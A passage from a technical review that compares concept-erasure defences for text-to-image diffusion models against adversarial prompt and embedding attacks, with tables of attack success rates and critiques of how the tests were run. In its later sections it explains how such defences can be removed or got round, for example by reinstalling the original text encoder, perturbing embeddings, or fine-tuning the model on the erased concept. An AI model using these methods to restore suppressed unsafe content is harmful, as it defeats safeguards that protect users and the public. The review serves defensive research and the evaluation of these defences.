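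In the original encoder, the two groups were separable at every layer. TEA made them less separable at every transformer layer, especially the last ones, which suggests that the encoder still processes the concept in earlier layers and suppresses much of it later. Concept prompts remained almost perfectly separable from everyday COCO captions, so TEA had not made all prompts alike.

DES reduced the separability of concept prompts and anchors less than TEA did. This alone does not make DES a weaker defence, because DES moves unsafe prompts to distant safe embeddings instead of matching them to anchors. A classifier may still recognise these prompts even though they no longer produce the concept. Because the bound is only an upper limit, R_c can be low even when d is large. A low separability score is also limited evidence for TEA, because a linear classifier trained on averaged vectors may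 miss differences that a more complex classifier, or one that receives each vector separately, could find.

### Stable Diffusion v3.5 and FLUX.1

Stable Diffusion v3.5-large has three text encoders, CLIP-L/14, CLIP-bigG/14 and T5-XXL, and a transformer in place of the U-Net. Farashah and colleagues trained each encoder with its own discriminator. The table shows their results for nudity.

| Model | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average ASR | FID | CLIP score |
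|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.30% | 37.97% | 47.11% | 42.79% | – | 32.25 |
| DES | 17.70% | 32.91% | 23.97% | 24.86% | 8.87 | 32.12 |
| TEA | 5.40% | 6.33% | 10.74% | 7.49% | 11.03 | 31.13 |

TEA's average ASR is less than a third of DES's, but TEA also changed harmless pictures more. Its CLIP score is 1.12 points below the original model's, while DES's is 0.13 below. A comparison at equal image quality would show how much of TEA's advantage comes from stronger settings.

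The attack prompts are also a weaker test of this model than of older ones. Without a defence, they succeeded in only 42.79% of cases, compared with 92.58% on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Farashah and colleagues report white-box attacks only for v1.4, so the 7.49% is a success rate for existing prompts and doesn't measure how often a white-box attack on the newer encoders would succeed.

FLUX.1-dev shares two text encoders with v3.5, CLIP-L/14 and T5-XXL. Farashah and colleagues installed the versions they had trained for v3.5 in FLUX.1-dev without further training, and the average ASR fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Ring-A-Bell's prompts still succeeded in 48.10% of cases, but some of these were false alarms in which NudeNet flagged clothed people. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety, rated 16.46% of the same pictures as unsafe.

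In this test, DES had an ASR of 65.82% on Ring-A-Bell's prompts, compared with 11.21% in Ahn and Jung's own FLUX.1 test. The two groups also got different results for the unmodified model on MMA's prompts (67.90% and 36.40%), so their test conditions must have differed, and neither DES figure can be compared directly with the other group's results.

### LEAF and typing changes

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, train CLIP's text encoder for a different kind of robustness. Their method, Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning (LEAF), keeps a prompt's embedding stable when someone changes a few characters. For each caption S, training minimises

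max ‖T(S) − T_θ(S′)‖² over edited captions S′ with at most k changes,

where T is the original encoder and a change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The loss comes from an earlier method for image encoders, which runs PGD inside an ℓ∞ ball around each picture. Characters don't allow such gradient steps, so LEAF tries out edits.

For each caption, the attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and again keeps the one that raises the loss most. It excludes edits that create a new English word, such as "boat" to "goat", because the encoder should respond to a real change of meaning. Attacking a batch of 128 sentences takes 3.23 seconds, compared with 118.19 seconds for Charmer-20, a more thorough character attack.

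Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the encoder on 80,000 captions with k = 1 and tested it on news classification, where Charmer-20 changed one character per text. The training raised accuracy under attack by 18.7 points. Training on one random edit per caption, with no search, raised it by 9.9 points, about half as much.

They then installed LEAF encoders in SDXL and used Charmer-20 to find the character edits that moved each caption's embedding furthest from the original. When one or more characters were changed, pictures from the LEAF version matched the original captions better than those from unmodified SDXL. In five examples with two changed characters, the unmodified model produced something completely different for two captions. The LEAF version produced pictures resembling the intended ones for all five, though with some mistakes, such as the wrong number of objects.

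LEAF makes a model better at producing what the user meant, whereas concept erasure has to prevent this when the user wants a forbidden concept. LEAF's loss moves the embedding of "churxh" towards that of "church", so a misspelled request for a church becomes more likely to produce one. LEAF also made captions easier to recover from their embeddings. A gradient-based search recovered 46.4% of the words with the LEAF version of CLIP-L/14, up from 34.4% with the original. This makes the encoder easier to interpret, but it could also help an attacker who has found a harmful embedding and needs text that produces it.

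A developer could use LEAF's loss for erasure by replacing the original encoder T with one that already maps "church" to something harmless. Training would then move the embedding of "churxh" towards the harmless one too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test this, and they leave out the addition of whole tokens because it often changes a sentence's meaning. The defence would therefore cover only small typing changes, not the whole tokens that UnlearnDiffAtk adds.

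## How robustness is tested and how far the results hold

Published scores for different defences are hard to compare because each team chose its own prompts, attacks and detectors. Yin and colleagues compare eight erasure methods on nudity in one table, but they copied many of the figures from earlier papers. Scores also depend heavily on whether the attacker searches for new prompts or reuses old ones, and on whether the search has to produce text.

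### Eight methods on one concept

The test uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 142 prompts from I2P, with one image per prompt. An attack counts as successful if NudeNet detects body parts with a confidence of at least 0.45. Asterisks mark figures that Yin and colleagues remeasured under their own conditions. Unmarked figures come from earlier papers, except those for S-GRACE, which is Yin and colleagues' own method. CLIP scores are multiplied by 100, and FID uses 30,000 captions.

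| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | Ordinary prompts | Average ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100%* | 100%* | 100%* | 92.25%* | 98.06% | 14.05* | 31.34* |
| ESD | 80.00% | 75.00% | 26.06%* | 14.00% | 48.77% | 14.36* | 30.12* |
| RECE | 65.49% | 64.79% | 13.38% | 15.49%* | 39.79% | 14.45* | 30.95 |
| RACE | 47.00% | 49.00% | 19.72%* | 5.00% | 30.18% | 16.05* | 29.42* |
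| Receler | 42.25%* | 31.20% | 1.10% | 26.76%* | 25.33% | 14.10 | 31.02 |
| STEREO | 30.99%* | 29.58%* | 7.75%* | 3.52%* | 17.96% | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| CPE | 30.28% | 37.32%* | 0.00% | 3.52%* | 17.78% | 13.89 | 31.19 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.72% | 16.90%* | 7.75%* | 16.38% | 15.04* | 29.30* |
| S-GRACE | 12.68% | 14.79% | 5.63% | 2.11% | 8.80% | 15.01 | 29.44 |

S-GRACE has the lowest success rates for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, the two attacks that use the model's gradients. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds on 18 pictures against S-GRACE and 30 against AdvUnlearn, a difference of 8.45 points. If the prompts were a random sample and the two results independent, this difference would have a standard error of about 4.4 points. S-GRACE is therefore probably more robust to this attack, but the evidence is not overwhelming, and the calculation ignores variation between training runs. CPE and STEREO differ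 by one picture.

Yin and colleagues copied results from other papers when they judged the test conditions to be the same, which adds more uncertainty. For ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk, they used the 80% from the RACE paper, but the AdvUnlearn paper gives 73.24% and the RECE paper gives 66.20%. These groups may have trained ESD differently or used different detector settings. The range of almost 14 points is wider than the gap between S-GRACE and AdvUnlearn.

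Receler's row combines results from different sets of prompts. With 142 prompts, each picture counts for 0.70 percentage points, so neither 31.20% nor 1.10% is a possible result. Both figures come from Receler's paper, while those for ordinary prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk are new measurements.

RACE's row may even pair one model's robustness with another's image quality, if Yin and colleagues trained their own copy of RACE. Its developers reported an FID of 25.16 on 5,000 captions, and Yin and colleagues measured 16.05 on 30,000. FID tends to be higher for smaller samples, which explains part of the difference. But the increase over ESD was also smaller in Yin and colleagues' measurements, at 1.69 compared with the developers' 6.28.

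The average ASR is of limited use because an attacker can choose the strongest attack. AdvUnlearn's average of 16.38% includes the 7.75% for ordinary prompts, while UnlearnDiffAtk alone reaches 21.13%. Someone who tried all four approaches on every prompt would succeed on at least 21.13% of prompts, and on up to 65.50% if no two approaches worked on the same prompt. The share of prompts that at least one attack breaks would be a better summary, but calculating it requires the results for each prompt.

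### Objects and styles

The ranking varies by concept. This table gives the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk for one artist's style and four objects, with 50 prompts each. A tench is a fish.

| Method | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Garbage truck | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 36% | 68% | 60% | 30%* | 42%* |
| RECE | 64%* | 54%* | 40%* | 12%* | 10%* |
| RACE | 4% | 38% | 38% | 4%* | 14%* |
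| Receler | 0%* | 6%* | 36%* | 2%* | 6%* |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 6% | 14% | 2% | 8% |
| S-GRACE | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Receler is as robust as AdvUnlearn for churches but not for parachutes. RACE does well on garbage trucks, but that model's FID is 26.13, compared with 14.05 for the original, so some of the robustness may come from general damage to the model. A measured attack success rate of 0% on 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level.

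Some entries in the table look like copying errors. Zhang and colleagues reported 8% for garbage trucks and 4% for tench, but the table lists 2% and 8%, without asterisks. ESD also has the same CLIP score and FID for churches and tench, although the two models should have been trained separately. These apparent errors don't change the overall picture, but they are another reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

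### AdvUnlearn's two averages

Farashah and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 1.38% for nudity against AdvUnlearn, less than a tenth of the 16.38% above. Both groups tested AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| | Yin and colleagues | Farashah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| P4D | 19.72% | 1.10% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 16.90% | 0.93% |
| Also in the average | Ordinary prompts (7.75%), UnlearnDiffAtk (21.13%) | MMA (2.10%) |
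| NudeNet threshold | 0.45 | 0.6, but 0.45 for MMA |

The choice of attacks explains little of the gap, because the means are still 18.31% and 1.02% when only P4D and Ring-A-Bell, which appear in both averages, are counted.

The two P4D tests probably differ mainly in which model the prompts were optimised against. The 19.72% comes from optimising prompts against AdvUnlearn itself. Farashah and colleagues instead used a published collection of P4D prompts to represent an attacker without access to the model. Those prompts exploit weaknesses in whichever model their creators attacked, and AdvUnlearn may not have the same weaknesses.

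This explanation applies less clearly to Ring-A-Bell, which never uses the denoising network. Ring-A-Bell uses a text encoder, which AdvUnlearn changes, but Yin and colleagues don't say in their description of the attack whether they used the original encoder or the trained one. The prompts were also different. The 16.90% rate corresponds to 24 of 142 pictures, and 0.93% fits one of 107.

The higher detector threshold also lowers the second average. Measuring this effect would require scoring the same pictures at both thresholds. The threshold is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the averages, because AdvUnlearn's rate for MMA was also low, at 0.45.

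The 1.38% is therefore evidence that a private, hosted model with AdvUnlearn would resist people who copy known attack prompts. It is weak evidence of how the model would fare against someone who can run a new search on it. The 16.38% is more relevant to that case, and the 21.13% for UnlearnDiffAtk is more relevant still.

### What the detector counts

The choice of detector can matter more than the threshold. Farashah and colleagues scored the same pictures from FLUX.1-dev with both NudeNet and LlavaGuard. The table shows the share each detector flagged before and after the researchers installed their trained encoders.

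| Attack prompts | Original, NudeNet | Original, LlavaGuard | TEA, NudeNet | TEA, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 11.50% | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 46.84% | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 20.66% | 13.22% | 0.83% |

For Ring-A-Bell, TEA reduced the number of pictures flagged by NudeNet by a third and the number flagged by LlavaGuard by almost two thirds. So the choice of detector affects how much the defence appears to help, as well as the absolute rates. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX's realistic skin texture triggers NudeNet more easily. But they don't report a count based on human judgements, so it is unknown how many real cases LlavaGuard missed.

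A model can also score well on a detector-based test by failing to draw anything recognisable. In another experiment, Farashah and colleagues erased celebrities' faces and measured how often a classifier still recognised them. A picture with no face counts as a successful erasure. With one celebrity erased, only 70.8% of AdvUnlearn's pictures for that person contained a detectable face. At least 96.8% of TEA's pictures did in every test, so TEA was still drawing people, but not the erased ones.

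### Searches that need not end in text

CCE, which does not have to produce text, succeeds much more often against AdvUnlearn than the text attacks do. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six concepts.

| Concept | PEZ | PH2P | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 3.52% | 5.63% | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 2% | 4% | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 0% | 0% | 14% | 48% |
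| Tench | 0% | 2% | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 4% | 6% | 8% | 44% |

CCE's lowest success rate, 24% for tench, is higher than UnlearnDiffAtk's highest. For churches, CCE succeeds six times as often. CCE learns a single embedding from several pictures of the concept and inserts it into every test prompt, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk runs a new search for each prompt.

When Yin and colleagues ran CCE on AdvUnlearn, it restored nudity in 57.75% of cases, compared with 39.44% in another paper. Neither paper explains the difference of 26 pictures, which could come from the training pictures, the number of search steps or the detector. If the detectors were comparable, the higher figure is the better guide to AdvUnlearn's robustness, because the lower one may only mean that the search stopped too early.

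S-GRACE stops UnlearnDiffAtk better than AdvUnlearn does, but it is no better protected against CCE, which uses learned embeddings. CCE restored nudity in 85 pictures (59.86%) for S-GRACE, compared with 82 for AdvUnlearn. Yin and colleagues attribute this weakness to S-GRACE's single-sample search, which captures the concept less fully than CCE's much longer search.

STEREO shows the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 5.63% under CCE and 30.99% under UnlearnDiffAtk. In its developers' tests, DES also had a lower ASR under CCE (5.76%) than under UnlearnDiffAtk (18.31%). An attacker who can choose any vectors can still do at least as well as one limited to text tokens, because every token has an embedding and the attacker can use the ones that UnlearnDiffAtk found. Vectors can therefore break STEREO on at least 30.99% of the prompts. CCE missed many of these, perhaps because STEREO trains on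 the kind of embedding that CCE finds. A stronger continuous test would optimise several vectors separately for each prompt.

Whether CCE recovers knowledge or supplies it matters more for judging erasure than for preventing harmful pictures, since the user gets the picture either way. CCE's low success rate against STEREO suggests that an embedding cannot supply just anything. A general failure to follow prompts is not an obvious explanation for that rate, because STEREO's CLIP score is higher than AdvUnlearn's. But STEREO may have blocked the route from embeddings to the concept without removing the knowledge, and other tests found that it was worse at drawing unrelated objects. A useful control would be to run CCE on pictures of a newly designed object that the model cannot have seen. If that worked as well as it does for churches, CCE's success would be little evidence of what the model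 had retained.

### Attackers who know the defence

Training a model to resist attacks changes it, so prompts that worked before may fail while others would succeed. An attacker with access to the defended model can search for prompts that work against it, and one who also knows how the defence works can aim the search at its weakest part. Developers who test only with old prompts will miss both kinds of attack, as AdvUnlearn's results for P4D illustrate.

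GLoCE, another example, adds a small gated module to the denoising network for each erased concept. With ten celebrities erased, 5.2% of its pictures from ordinary prompts still showed a recognisable celebrity, but UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 38% in Farashah and colleagues' test. Under the same attack, the rates were 6% for AdvUnlearn (three of 50 pictures) and 4% for TEA (two of 50).

Jing and colleagues tested their own defence, PromptSafe, by using PGD against the training of its defensive vector and the gate that sets the vector's strength. LPIPS measures visual difference from reference pictures, and lower scores are better.

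| Test | Unsafe pictures | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.25% | 26.10 | 0.697 |
| Attack on the vector's training | 9.13% | 26.16 | 0.696 |
| Attack on the gate | 11.00% | 24.59 | 0.717 |

The attack on the gate did more damage because it affected both harmful and harmless prompts. The gate gives each prompt a risk score γ between 0 and 1, and the model scales the defensive vector by γ. The attack lowered the average score for harmful prompts from 0.99 to 0.59, which weakened the defence. It raised the average for harmless prompts from 0.07 to 0.34, so the model applied about a third of the vector's strength to prompts that needed almost none. The gate's accuracy fell from 99.13% to 69.63% on harmful prompts and from 93.00% to 81.50% on harmless ones.

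The unattacked rate of 6.25% is well above the 2.36% that Jing and colleagues give as their main result. They trained the version in this test for 500 steps, but they don't explain why its rate is higher. The increases are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

Neither attack closely matches what a real user could do. Perturbing the training requires access to the developer's training process. Perturbing the gate's input requires control of the software, and someone with that control could set γ to zero instead. The tests measure how sensitive each part is to perturbation, and the gate is clearly more sensitive. A harder test would search for an input to the complete system that both lowers the gate's score and restores the unwanted content.

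Jing and colleagues also tested PromptSafe on 200 prompts from two published jailbreak methods. It reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 13.75% to 1.25% for one method and from 8.40% to 0.42% for the other. These are weak tests, because most of the prompts failed even without a defence.

### Limits that follow from a defence's position

Some limits follow from where a defence sits in the model. Those in the table below are inferred from the designs, not from test results. The third column covers a perturbation added to the text embedding c after the text encoder has run.

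| Position | Examples | Can it act on a perturbation of c? | How someone with the model's files could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector in front of the prompt | PromptSafe | No | Leave out the vector |
| Text encoder | AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE, DES, TEA | No | Install the original encoder |
| Layers added to the U-Net | Receler | Yes | Skip the added layers |
| U-Net weights | RACE, STEREO | Yes | Install the original U-Net, if it is public |

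For a defence in the text encoder, the weakness has a simple form. Let T be the original encoder, T_θ the trained one and p a prompt such as "a church by a lake". The denoising network normally receives T_θ(p). Adding

δ = T(p) − T_θ(p)

gives it T(p), exactly what it received before the defence. The picture is then the one the original model would have drawn from the same noise. No search is necessary, only a copy of the original encoder. The δ may be too large for a given epsilon ball, but that limit does not bind someone who runs the model at home.

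RACE can respond to such a perturbation, but T(p) may lie well outside the small region it trains on.

Where the defence is placed matters little for Stable Diffusion v1.4, since anyone can download the unerased model. It matters more for a future open model that the developer releases only in its erased form. If that model uses a standard public encoder such as CLIP or T5, a user can replace the trained encoder with the public one. A defence in the U-Net's weights would be harder to undo, because the original U-Net would not be available.

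A hosted service that accepts only text avoids this weakness, so the relevant measure is how often attacks with typed prompts succeed. Users may still be able to find such prompts by using a similar public model.

### Broad and narrow concepts

The results are best for concepts with a clear visual meaning. Yin and colleagues used 101 I2P prompts for violence and 98 for illegal activity, and the Q16 classifier judged whether each picture was harmful.

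| Concept and model | Ordinary prompts | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, original model | 42.57% | 100% | 100% |
| Violence, RACE | 11.00% | 75.00% | 68.00% |
| Violence, S-GRACE | 6.93% | 38.61% | 37.62% |
| Illegal activity, original model | 37.76% | 95.92% | 96.94% |
| Illegal activity, RACE | 20.00% | 85.00% | 80.00% |
| Illegal activity, S-GRACE | 12.24% | 66.33% | 73.47% |

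UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeds against S-GRACE in nearly three quarters of its attempts to generate images of illegal activity. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the more complex meaning of such concepts.

The test makes the results harder to interpret. Fewer than half of the ordinary prompts led the original model to a harmful picture, but UnlearnDiffAtk raised the rate to nearly 100%. The attack can therefore produce harmful content that the prompt alone did not, even in a model from which nothing has been erased. Q16 also detects harm in general, so a violent picture may count as a success when the concept being tested is illegal activity. The figures for RACE come from RACE's own paper, which did not name a suitable detector for either concept, so their comparison with S-GRACE is uncertain.

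Very specific concepts are much easier to erase robustly. Yin and colleagues erased "a flamingo standing in a snowy mountain landscape" and attacked the model with UnlearnDiffAtk on 50 prompts. Both S-GRACE and RACE reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to zero. RACE lowered the CLIP score more, to 27.43, compared with 31.12 for S-GRACE and 31.43 for the original model.

Erasing a combination of concepts, such as flamingos with snowy mountains, poses a different problem because the image model should still be able to generate each concept separately. Yin and colleagues improved preservation of the separate concepts by instructing the language model that writes the harmless anchor prompts to protect them. They illustrate the improvement with pictures but report no success rate for the separate concepts.

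### Fine-tuning after erasure

All the attacks so far leave the model's weights unchanged. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the model on a few pictures of the erased concept. This can use the same denoising loss as an embedding attack, but it updates the weights instead of the embedding. CCE adjusts the 768 numbers in one token's embedding, whereas fine-tuning can adjust millions of weights.

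Farashah and colleagues do not test relearning and list resistance to it as future work. An attacker would hardly need relearning to defeat a defence in a public text encoder, because reinstalling the original encoder is easier. Relearning is a more serious threat to a model whose original U-Net was never released.

Low ASRs for prompt and embedding attacks do not predict how a model will respond to fine-tuning. Nothing in RACE's loss, for example, discourages later updates from reversing the erasure. A relearning test would fine-tune the model on increasing numbers of pictures and measure how soon the concept returned. It would also need to compare the model with one that had never learned the concept, since fine-tuning can teach new concepts too.

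### Newer text encoders and guarantees

Most of these results concern CLIP, and some of the reasoning behind them does not apply to T5. Farashah and colleagues point out that each position in T5 receives information from the whole prompt, not just from earlier positions as in CLIP. A vector added at the end of a T5 prompt can therefore influence the output for every word, and a defence trained only on prefixes might miss such an attack.

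FLUX.1-dev also uses two encodings of the prompt, a single summary vector from CLIP and a sequence of vectors from T5, so an attacker could perturb either or both. TEA's average ASR of 24.51% on this model comes from existing prompts that nobody optimised against its trained encoders. AdvUnlearn's P4D rate was about 18 times as high when the attack targeted the defended model, but the increase may not be similar here. White-box attacks on these newer models would be the most useful next test.

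Unlike an ASR, a certified bound would cover every perturbation in a ball, including those that no search has found. Let h(c) be the probability that the model draws a church from text embedding c. If h could never change by more than K per unit of distance, then

h(c + δ) ≤ h(c) + K‖δ‖₂.

RACE's ball allows perturbations up to 24.3 units long. If the probability at c were 1%, keeping it below 10% throughout the ball would require K to be at most 0.09/24.3, or about 0.0037. Proving such a small K would be difficult, because c influences the picture at every denoising step and the effects can add up.

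TEA's concept-risk bound limits an average over prompts and allows individual failures, so it is not a guarantee of this kind. Yin and colleagues describe S-GRACE as heuristic. They have no proof that its small-sample search approaches the result of an exact search, and they do not know precisely where the boundary lies between the erased concept and its harmless substitute.
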